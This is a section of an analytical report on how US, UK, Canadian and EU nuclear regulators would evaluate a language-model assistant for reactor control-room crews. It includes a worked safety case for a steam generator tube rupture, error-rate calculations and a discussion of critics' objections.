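In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began assessing whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply, were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute wrote the report, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the NRC published it in October 2024. The report concluded that the framework was generally sufficient but identified 71 guides, roughly one in seven, with possible gaps. The gaps fall into eight categories, and the second column of the table below suggests how each might matter for an assistant.

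| Possible gap | Relevance to an assistant |
|---|---|
| Guides that imply a person performs an action | The guide may not consider a person acting on software's instructions |
| Special computations | The model may work out a margin or estimate instead of calling approved code |
| Testing before and during start-up | A new plant's test programme may leave out the assistant |
| Control-room conditions under autonomous operation | Little, while a crew is present |
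| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | A model may need different checks from a pump or a sensor |
| Software for critical applications | Existing guides assume software whose code reviewers can follow |
| Radiation safety support | An assistant may give advice on doses or protective equipment |
| Miscellaneous, including training and human factors | Crews may accept wrong advice or lose skills |

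Training and human factors are both in the miscellaneous category, though they probably matter most for an assistant that advises operators. This may only reflect how the researchers sorted the guides, but a reader who judged importance by category name could overlook both topics.

The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and testing of AI computations. It also suggested a pilot programme and a study of other agencies' work. In *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, Lamb names the US regulators of medicines and aviation as possible models. At that workshop, companies asked for a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies explore a new technology together before anyone applies to use it.

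"Generally sufficient" means that existing rules can apply to AI, not that it is clear what evidence would satisfy them. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis of the NRC similarly said that the regulations were fairly flexible, but that it was harder to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them. The agency was then considering whether to write a single guide for all uses of AI.

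By September 2025, an NRC working group had narrowed the choice. Dennis lists nine options:

- **Preferred:** a technical report in the agency's NUREG series, a research information letter, interim guidance for reviewers, a desk guide for staff, or a universal regulatory guide on AI.
- **Less desirable:** revising existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, changing nothing, or starting a new rulemaking.

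The group based this partly on how mature the technology was and which uses it knew about. It recommended that each technical area choose the document that suits it, starting with uses that are close to deployment, such as equipment monitoring. That order makes sense given the agency's limited staff. But guidance on assistants that advise crews would then come late, because nobody has announced such a product, and suppliers may hesitate to develop one without knowing what the NRC will require. Dennis acknowledges part of this problem, which is that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

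### A mock review of an AI safety application

The NRC has practised reviewing AI with two national laboratories. Argonne prepared a mock application, and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise. The application was for PRO-AID, the fault-finding program described earlier, on the same liquid-sodium facility. This time PRO-AID had no language model attached, so reviewers could analyse it much more easily.

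Sandia first asked whether the application was ready for review, using a scale with four levels in each of five areas. The last column shows where current assistants fall on that scale, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Area | Lowest level | Highest level | A procedure assistant today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence, with tests on end users | Level 2 if it has only benchmark scores |
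| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing | Level 2, because testers know that wording affects answers but have not measured it for crews |
| Transparency | A black box | Users have an accurate mental model of the system | Level 4 is plausible for exact display, but not for free-form answers |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in the system's integrity | Depends on the plant's network and index |
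| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task | Unknown without crew trials |

A supplier can use the scale to quickly find missing evidence. For example, a good score on the operator licensing exam would earn only the second level for performance, which covers tests on broad benchmarks. The third level requires tests on the specific task.

The top level for usability is a questionable target in a control room. A display that adapts to each user could show two operators different layouts of the same step, making a peer check harder. It could also fail the section 50.59 screening for the same reason as NEI's customisable screens. An assistant that reaches the highest level in every row may therefore not be the safest one. Vilim and colleagues similarly note that the most accurate AI model may not give the safest overall system.

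The second stage was a safety evaluation, in which reviewers sent questions as they would in a real case. They asked how the developers had divided their data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when a faulty sensor was removed. They also asked how the tool would fit with the plant's maintenance procedures, what performance would be good enough for deployment, and how staff would decide when to recalibrate it.

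Most of these questions would apply to an assistant, but a reviewer would also need to ask others, such as what the assistant does when two documents conflict and how often crews accept a wrong limit from it.

Vilim and colleagues conclude that applicants should think about deployment while still developing a system. They leave for later work the important problem of how to derive the required accuracy from the AI's effect on plant safety. Until someone solves it, a reviewer has no firm basis for deciding whether 99% or 99.99% of steps must be right.

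They expected to publish a full report in early 2026. The agenda for an NRC symposium that March still listed it as a draft, and no final version appears to be public.

### The US position at the end of 2026

Part 53, the voluntary route for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Designers can set safety objectives and show how their plants meet them, with fewer fixed methods. K&L Gates notes that risk calculations are central to safety classification under Part 53 but mostly supplementary under the older rules. A designer could include an assistant from the start, but would then have to include it in those calculations, where the missing data on crews would again be a problem.

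Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to revise all its regulations. The July proposal on section 50.59 is part of that work. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Power Magazine that the agency aimed to have the commissioners review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal would also offer some applicants a simpler alternative to the Appendix B quality rules. Under that alternative, the NRC could stop overseeing certain suppliers. Overseeing the supplier of a safety-related assistant would be valuable because the supplier may be the only party that can inspect the model.

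The NRC also has fewer people to do the reviews. According to FedScoop, it is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) mentions that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A first application for a control-room assistant would need reviewers who understand both reactor operations and language models, and few people anywhere do.

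The NRC is preparing a new AI strategy, due within months of its September 2026 workshop. At the workshop, its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the agency needs to understand what a licensee's AI does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The NRC has not yet published criteria for judging these points for an operator aid.

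### The United Kingdom

UK law sets goals and leaves the licensee to show how it meets them. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence, and several would affect an assistant:

- Condition 22 requires the licensee to control changes to an existing plant and to rank them by their importance to safety.
- Condition 24 requires written operating instructions for work that may affect safety.
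- Conditions 10 and 12 cover training and the competence of staff.
- Condition 14 covers the production and assessment of safety cases.

In the UK, the licensee ranks the change by safety significance and prepares a safety case. People who were not involved in writing the safety case then review it. Minor changes can go ahead under the licensee's own arrangements, while the most significant ones need agreement from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A document search tool would probably count as a minor change, but a tool that gives a crew emergency guidance would probably need ONR's agreement, because an error could cause serious harm.

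By law, the licensee must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a further precaution unless the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An inspector would therefore ask why the plant needs a language model at all. If a conventional computerised procedure prevented the same crew errors, the licensee would struggle to justify the riskier choice. But if trials showed that an assistant greatly reduced accidents at modest cost, the licensee would need a good reason not to use it.

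UK licensees often justify a decision by showing that they followed recognised good practice, but there is little of it for AI. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that ONR brought together an expert panel because of this gap. The panel chose two applications to explore in a sandbox: using AI to target plant maintenance, and a real-time use. Neither was a conversational assistant. A sandbox doesn't grant permission, so a licensee that took part would still need to make its own case.

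In 2024, the UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators thought AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely to arrive soon. *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector*, published by the UK regulator ONR, quotes their advice to start from existing nuclear standards and then consider what is different about AI. For important computer systems, ONR already expects two separate lines of evidence: proof that the developers worked to a high standard, and independent checks of the finished product. An assistant's supplier might be able to provide the first for its display software, but few suppliers of general-purpose models could show that they had built the model to a nuclear standard.

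### Canada

The CNSC appears to have no separate approval route for AI. A Canadian plant operates within its licensing basis, which consists of the applicable law, the conditions of its licence, and the safety measures described in the licence application and supporting documents. The licensee must notify the CNSC in writing of certain changes within that basis, and must get the Commission's approval before making any change that would take the plant outside it.

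The decision about the assistant would depend on what the licensee had promised. If the licensee's documents describe how operators use approved procedures, an extra screen that displays the same text could fit within the existing licensing basis. An assistant that worded its own emergency instructions would be much harder to fit. Even when a change is within the basis, Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) staff can ask detailed questions, since they can examine the licensee's design and human factors work and inspect the result.

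The Canadian test is less mechanical than section 50.59, which uses eight fixed questions. The CNSC therefore has more room to consider an unfamiliar risk, such as persuasive wrong advice, but suppliers find it harder to predict what a plant will need.

### The European Union

In EU countries, national nuclear regulators still decide what a plant may do. The EU's AI Act would add a second set of duties, and it is the only system described here that regulates AI as a product.

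The Act lists AI systems used as "safety components" in managing and operating the electricity supply as high-risk. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A system that only searched old reports would be unlikely to qualify. The assistant in this comparison would probably qualify if crews used it in emergencies, because a wrong instruction could endanger people.

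A supplier could dispute this because the Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, while the assistant only advises a crew that has other protection. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that only displays exact text might qualify, though the argument is weaker if the tool also chooses the procedure. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

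The Act requires a high-risk system to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Its design must let people oversee it effectively, and those people must remain aware of automation bias. None of these requirements sets a maximum error rate.

For this group of uses, suppliers generally assess their own compliance and then apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. So the mark would not mean that an outside expert had tested the assistant in a control room, and it would not replace the nuclear regulator's decision. A substantial change to the system, which could include replacing the language model, would require a new assessment.

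These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the date for this group now appears to be 2 December 2027. A plant that began developing an assistant today would probably finish after that date, so its designers should plan for the duties from the start.

### RegLab and other international work

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency runs a project called RegLab, in which regulators, operators and technology companies together examine a hypothetical use of AI. Its topics have moved closer to plant operations. The earlier pilot covered autonomous maintenance planning and the generation of safety documents (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2025). The first full cycle, from August to October 2025, considered AI that monitors live data from many sensors for behaviour outside the normal range.

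Participants wrote a mock case for the system and discussed it over two workshops. Regulatory and technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US supported the project. The South Korean body was the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, whose researchers also built one of the reactor-control agents described earlier.

The participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They considered defence in depth essential, but still wanted AI systems to give reasons that people could measure and audit.

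The medical experiments described earlier support this conclusion, because explanations didn't reliably help people notice wrong advice. An assistant could explain clearly why 24% passes a 20% limit when 20% is the wrong limit. Only a check outside the explanation, such as comparing the limit with the approved file, would expose the error.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes safeguards that participants discussed, including a hybrid design, in which fixed rules or a physics model must support the AI's output, and a strict boundary that stops the AI from working in conditions outside its training. Such a boundary would often switch an assistant off during a severe accident, when crews might most want its help. That may be the right result, but a licensee couldn't count the assistant as a benefit in those accidents.

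The group was especially cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. It also noted that live access to plant data could help regulators but might shift legal responsibility. If an ONR or NRC inspector could see an assistant's answers as they appeared, a licensee might later argue that the regulator had known about a fault and done nothing.

RegLab participants proposed working groups to write guidance on testing AI, setting practical limits on its use, and managing the remaining risk. Later cycles, planned for 2026 and 2027, include AI in operational support, the topic closest to an assistant for crews. RegLab cannot approve anything, and regulators who agree in a workshop can still reach different decisions in their own countries.

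The NRC is also working with the French regulator, ASNR, and the German safety organisation GRS on a framework for natural language processing, the field that includes language models. The framework covers regulators' own use of the technology, such as classifying event reports. It may give their staff experience of how such tools fail, but it won't set requirements for licensees.

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards that many countries build into their own rules, but these don't bind a country unless it adopts them. The agency also supports a network on innovation at operating plants, with a working group on AI. In 2023, the IEC published TR 63468, a technical report on AI in nuclear facilities. The report gives information but sets no requirements, so a licensee couldn't claim compliance with it. For now, the IEC's 2025 standard on operator support systems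 is more useful for an application.

### One assistant under four systems

The table applies each system to the assistant used throughout this section, assuming that a plant wants it to guide steps in emergencies as well as routine work.

| System | Who makes the first decision | When the regulator must approve | Hardest thing to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | The licensee, under section 50.59 | If technical specifications change, or any of the eight answers is "yes" | That wrong advice causes no more than a minimal increase in risk |
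| UK | The licensee, under its own arrangements | If the change ranks as highly significant, or ONR asks to approve it | That no simpler tool would give the same benefit with less risk |
| Canada | The licensee, against its licensing basis | If the change goes outside that basis | That the assistant fits the safety measures already promised |
| EU | The supplier under the AI Act, and the licensee under national nuclear law | Depends on the national nuclear regulator | That people can oversee the assistant effectively |

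In all four systems, somebody other than the regulator first decides how serious the change is. A licensee could avoid the most demanding review by describing its assistant as an electronic copy of the procedures, even if operators used it mainly for its free-form answers. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking licensees to report any language model that crews can use on shift, whatever class or rank the licensee has given it. None of the four systems clearly requires such reports today.

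UK and US rules could also lead to different outcomes for an assistant that improves safety overall by preventing more crew errors than it causes. A UK licensee could present this as a reduction in risk. A US licensee could offset the harm with the benefit when answering some of the eight questions, but would still need a license amendment if the assistant's mistakes could cause a malfunction with a result the safety analysis had not considered.

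A supplier could use much of the same evidence in all four systems, including complete tests of the display, records of the model's errors, and crew trials with planted mistakes. The crew trials would transfer least well because Canadian, British and American crews differ in their training, staffing and procedures. Crews in Suffolk or Arizona might not catch the same share of the planted mistakes as crews in Ontario.

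## What a complete safety case would have to show

A plant that wanted an assistant in its control room would have to collect test results, crew trials and change records and combine them into one argument that the assistant is safe enough. UK engineers call such an argument a safety case, and UK nuclear licensees must produce one. US licensees write a safety analysis report instead, but they could organise their evidence the same way.

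Nobody appears to have published a safety case for an assistant that guides a crew, so the outline below is the author's own. It builds on research for the UK regulator, a method for simpler kinds of machine learning, and the evidence in earlier sections.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a common definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It dates the first formal use of a safety case to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

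A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant always shows the current limit for step 7". The evidence might be a log from software that compares every displayed step with the approved file. The argument explains why the log supports the claim, for example because the display takes its text from that same file. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) describes a stricter version of the method that also uses defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its argument might fail. A defeater could be that staff issued a new limit on paper before they updated the file. The licensee has to answer each defeater or weaken the claim.

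A claim must be specific before evidence can support it. For example, a plant could check that "the assistant shows every caution with its step", but "the assistant is reliable" is too vague to test.

### York's method for machine learning

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York adapted safety cases to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which adds evidence and part of the argument. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Developers turn this into measurable requirements, such as that the box the software draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process, which produces 34 items of safety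 evidence, to an emergency braking system.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. A tester can show a pedestrian detector a picture, compare its answer with the label and count the mistakes. But many questions to an assistant have no single right answer to use as a label. The last column below is this report's adaptation of AMLAS to assistants.

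| AMLAS stage | Pedestrian detector | Assistant built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Define the detector's job within the car | Include the crew, the display and the paper procedures |
| Safety requirements | Limit each kind of detection error | Limit errors in choosing a step; nobody can list every acceptable free-form answer |
| Data management | Collect and check labelled images | Justify the document index and test questions, because the supplier's training text is usually out of reach |
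| Model learning | Record how developers trained the model | Treat a bought model as a component with an unknown history |
| Verification | Compare detections with labels | Compare chosen steps with the right ones, and have experts mark free-form answers |
| Deployment | Test the detector in the car | Test the assistant with licensed crews |

AMLAS lets developers set less demanding requirements for a model when other equipment provides backup. People can count as backup too, but Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to account for automation bias, so a licensee couldn't just list the crew as a safeguard. AMLAS also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the licensee has to supply one from its own safety analysis.

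UK regulators' practical experience is also with narrower models. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two uses of AI, both of which analyse images with models trained on labelled examples. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with UK rules, but this finding is not a formal regulatory position and doesn't extend to language models.

In a broader study for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the consultancy Adelard concludes that developers are very unlikely to build enough confidence in the AI component itself, so the licensee has to justify the whole system around it. York researchers Habli, Hawkins and colleagues also take a whole-system approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025).

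Adelard offers three possible top-level claims for each hazard:

- A wrong output can't cause harm.
- A wrong output could cause harm, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
- A wrong output could cause harm, but the AI prevents greater harm elsewhere.

### A worked case: steam generator tube rupture

In a pressurised-water reactor, thousands of thin tubes in each steam generator separate the radioactive reactor coolant from the water that becomes steam for the turbine. If a tube breaks, coolant leaks into the steam side and can escape to the atmosphere through relief valves. The crew must find and isolate the damaged generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure until the leak stops.

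The crew does much of this by hand, and the plant's safety analysis assumes that they finish before the damaged generator fills with water. The assistant in this case is the one from the previous section, which has a one-way data link, displays approved steps exactly and gives free-form answers.

A wrong answer could clearly cause harm here, so the case has to rely on prevention. Its top claim is that, during a tube rupture at this plant, a licensed crew using this version of the assistant is no more likely to allow a harmful release than the same crew using the approved procedures alone. Six smaller claims support it:

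1. **Scope:** the assistant handles only tube-rupture procedures and questions about them, and cannot send commands.
2. **Selection:** it displays the right approved step, in the current revision.
3. **Bounded error:** its wrong answers are rarer than a stated limit.
4. **Detection:** the crew notices nearly all harmful wrong answers before acting on them.
5. **Safe loss:** the crew can still finish in time if the assistant fails at any point.
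6. **Control of changes:** the other five claims stay true after every change to the assistant or the plant.

### Scope and selection

A list of permitted procedures and an inspection of the one-way link would support most of the scope claim. Plants already have such links, and writing the list is ordinary engineering. The licensee would also need tests showing that the assistant declines questions outside its scope, and nobody has published such tests for plant procedures. In the Minecraft experiment, models often answered questions that their documents didn't cover.

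A second fault could invalidate the scope claim. During a tube rupture at the Ginna plant in New York in 1982, a relief valve stuck open after the crew used it to lower the coolant pressure. An assistant approved only for tube ruptures might keep answering after a fault like this, when the accident was no longer only a tube rupture. Conventional software would have to monitor for the conditions that require the crew to switch procedures, and withdraw the assistant when they appear.

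The selection claim is the easiest to support, with the complete tests of displayed steps and operating states described earlier. No plant has published such tests, but a plant could run them with today's tools.

An assistant can display the correct procedure step and still lead the crew to isolate the wrong steam generator. An approved step may tell the crew to close the steam valve on "the ruptured generator" without naming it. If the operator asks which one that is and the assistant says B when the broken tube is in A, the crew could isolate a healthy generator and go on releasing steam from the damaged one. Adelard separates AI that provides information from AI that gives advice, and considers advice much harder to justify. An assistant that displays the step and then identifies the generator would be doing both.

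### Bounded error and detection

The licensee has to say how many wrong answers it can accept. It can work this out by rearranging the earlier risk formula:

acceptable error rate = acceptable added risk ÷ (frequency of ruptures × share of errors the crew misses)

Suppose a plant averages one tube rupture per 300 years of operation, and every harmful answer the crew misses leads to the worst outcome. The second assumption is pessimistic, since crews can often recover from a mistake. The NRC's threshold for a very small added risk is 1 in a million per year for core damage and 1 in 10 million per year for a large early release of radioactivity. The stricter threshold may matter more here, because a leak through a broken tube can bypass the containment building.

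| Acceptable added risk per year | If the crew misses 5% | If the crew misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (core damage) | A harmful answer in 1 of 170 ruptures | 1 of 1,700 |
| 1 in 10 million (large early release) | 1 of 1,700 | 1 of 17,000 |

The licensee therefore can't set the error limit until it knows how many of the assistant's errors crews miss. Evidence that the assistant meets the limit would come from simulated tube ruptures in different steam generators, with different leak sizes, faulty instruments and questions in operators' own words. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,700 would take about 5,000 of these simulations without a harmful answer, and no such tests exist. Even if the assistant passed them all, the claim could be wrong if the tests left out a fault that causes the same error every time. For example, the assistant might always name the wrong generator when one particular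 radiation monitor fails.

The detection claim needs trials in which the assistant names the wrong generator to crews who aren't expecting an error. Nobody has run these either. The results for doctors and pilots give reason to doubt that crews would notice, and Adelard warns that some wrong outputs have no visible symptoms. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates undetectable failures that significantly affect safety functions as high risk, and detectable ones as medium. Adelard adds that even an advisory system can be high-risk if it could mislead operators about critical operations.

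An operator who has just read "generator B" in the assistant's answer may look for signs that confirm it, and may find them even if the answer is wrong, because levels in all the generators can swing after a trip. A safety claim that relies on the crew checking the panel would therefore fail. The claim would be stronger if the crew had to identify the generator from the instruments before asking the assistant.

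### Loss and changes

US crews already practise steam generator tube ruptures in simulators without an assistant, which is good evidence that they can handle a rupture when the assistant is unavailable from the start. Nobody has measured what happens when an assistant fails halfway through. The licensee would need to run simulator sessions in which the assistant fails at different steps, and compare the time each crew lost with the time left before the steam generator fills. The claim that crews can cope with losing the assistant could still be wrong if the display kept working but its readings stopped updating, because the crew might not notice.

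Plants already control changes to procedures, so part of the evidence for the last claim exists. Evidence for the language model is harder to provide. Adelard notes that changing a model or its training data can alter its behaviour in seemingly unrelated ways, so the licensee would have to repeat far more tests than after an ordinary software fix, and perhaps the hazard analysis too. The claim would fail if a supplier replaced the model without telling the plant.

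On today's evidence the safety case fails, mainly because the assistant gives free-form answers. A licensee could submit a narrower case for an assistant that only displays approved steps, which would have far fewer ways to be wrong. The crew would identify the damaged generator themselves, as they do now, and errors in the model's wording could no longer mislead them. The licensee would still need crew trials to show that people notice a wrong step.

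### Minimum requirements for the other uses

The same six claims apply to less demanding uses but need less evidence. In this table, R marks a US regulation, G marks NRC review guidance, and I marks the author's inference. Some of the guidance covers computerised procedures, so applying it to an assistant is also a small inference.

| Claim | Document search | Finding the right procedure | Guiding routine steps |
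|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No safeguards information on an ordinary networked system (R) | Only procedures the plant has issued (I) | Only listed tasks (I); licensed operators work the reactor controls (R) |
| Selection | A link to the source of every answer (I) | The latest approved version (G); the operator makes the final choice (G) | Unchanged approved text (G) |
| Bounded error | Information sent to the NRC is complete and accurate, whoever drafted it (R) | Every procedure tested in every operating state (I) | A limit based on the equipment involved (I) |
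| Detection | Staff open the source before using an answer in safety work (I) | The title stays on screen (G), and so do the entry conditions (I) | Trials with licensed crews (G), including planted errors (I) |
| Safe loss | Another way to search the records (I) | Backup copies of emergency procedures within reach (G) | The crew can find its place on paper in time (I) |
| Control of changes | A record of model and index versions (I) | Old revisions blocked before new ones take effect (I) | Each change assessed under section 50.59 (R); crew trials repeated for a new model (I) |

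None of the entries marked R or G sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that people must catch, so the licensee would have to justify both limits itself.

### The objection from Khlaaf and Guerra

The most detailed objection to language models in nuclear safety work concerns licensing documents. It was published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that companies misunderstand what these documents are for. Engineers come to understand a plant's hazards, compare designs and explain why the result is safe by writing them. If a model writes the documents, the engineers don't develop that understanding.

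They also expect convincing drafts to contain small errors and omissions that reviewers miss because of automation bias. They think checking a draft carefully enough to overcome this bias would probably take longer than writing it. They warn that attackers could tamper with a model or its training data, and that nobody can trace where all of that data came from.

AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* describes both of them as proponents of nuclear power, and quotes Guerra's view that it is safe "because we make it safe". She has worked for decades with the US, UK and international nuclear bodies, according to AI Now Institute's *New Work on AI Energy Infrastructure and Regulatory Safety*. She has also been Stroud's colleague at Adelard, so her agreement with Adelard's research is not fully independent.

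Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is weak. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. OpenAI had picked questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and the models had no documents to consult, so the scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 assistant with retrieval would perform. Guerra and Khlaaf compare the scores with the 95–99% reliability they say nuclear systems need, but quiz scores and equipment failure rates measure different things. Reactor protection also has a stricter standard than 99%. The claim for Sizewell B's protection system was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, or 99.9% reliability.

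In a review, NASA researchers found no good evidence that language models can write sound arguments for safety cases. They also warned that automating this work changes what people do and could make them more likely to fail. A licensee should take this seriously before having a model draft the safety case for its own assistant.

The point about understanding applies strongly to an assistant that composes instructions, like the Korean agent that wrote its own replacement steps, but only weakly to one that displays approved steps, because people have already analysed the accident and written the procedure. It also applies to crews, who could follow a series of correct steps without understanding why the damaged generator is filling.

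The objection about review is stronger in a control room than in licensing, because a crew dealing with a tube rupture has much less time to catch a mistake than a licensing engineer, who can return to a doubtful paragraph the next morning. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* nevertheless calls for a federal ban that would cover only permitting.

### Do citations and human review contain the risk?

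Developers and industry bodies usually respond that their tools cite sources and that people check the output. Atomic Canyon's assistant links answers to records, and Microsoft's partners describe their drafts as ready for review. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, on the agency's own use of AI: "We're always validating, always looking at the outputs".

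Citations make some errors easier to find. An engineer who sees a wrong temperature can open the cited page and correct it. But citations don't reveal an omitted caution or an outdated revision, as earlier examples showed. In the tube-rupture case, an answer naming generator B could cite the approved step on isolating "the ruptured generator", and the citation would look just as correct if the tube had broken in a different generator.

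A US Energy Department test offers some support for human review. According to FedScoop, the department used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, when a team would normally need four to six weeks. If a five-person team took five weeks, or about 1,000 working hours, review would have to take nearly five hours a page to cancel out the saving. Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction that review would take longer than writing therefore looks doubtful for this document, though it could be right for some others. FedScoop gives no count of errors in the draft, so its report doesn't establish the draft's quality.

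That advantage disappears when the reviewer is an operator, who could go straight to the approved step instead. Adelard describes how organisations can use a "human-in-the-loop" as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had no fair chance to catch. A rule that operators must verify every answer would put them in that position if the licensee had never tested whether they could. The industry's reply is reasonable for document search, but for emergency advice it assumes the detection claim, which has the least evidence of the claims.

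### Compared with what?

A safety case should compare the assistant with real crews, who also make mistakes. No assistant will be perfect, so a plant that required perfection would never use one, and its crews would go on making mistakes that a good but imperfect assistant could have prevented. Hawkins and colleagues accept the performance of an existing system as a basis for judging a new one, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments in its catalogue.

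The safety case should also compare the assistant with a conventional computerised procedure if the plant could install one instead. Suppose that in every 1,000 simulated ruptures, crews isolate the generator too late 30 times with paper procedures, 18 times with a computerised procedure and 16 times with the assistant. In 6 of those 16 cases, the assistant misleads the crew. Crews using the assistant fail 14 fewer times than with paper but only two fewer than with the computerised procedure, and the assistant introduces a kind of failure that the other software doesn't have. Adelard thinks an AI system with marginal benefits is unlikely to be justifiable if it brings significant new hazards.

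Such small differences would also be almost impossible to prove. Showing that the assistant beats paper in this example would take about 1,800 simulator sessions with each method, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that it beats the computerised procedure would take more than 65,000.

Measuring time takes much less effort. If isolation times typically vary by about four minutes either way, roughly 63 sessions with each method would be enough to detect a two-minute improvement. But the average could include a crew that quickly isolated the wrong generator, so a claim of net benefit would need both the timings and the trials with planted errors. The claim would also have to account for harm across every plant that shares the model.

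A different design might make the claim easier to support. Adelard suggests using AI as an independent check that alerts operators only when its result differs from a decision they have already made. In a tube rupture, the operator would use the instruments to identify steam generator A as the ruptured one, and the system would send an alert only if its analysis of the levels and radiation indicated B. A wrong alert could still lead a crew to abandon a correct decision, so trials would have to count those cases too. But crews would continue to diagnose the fault themselves, and every disagreement would leave a record of which diagnosis was correct.
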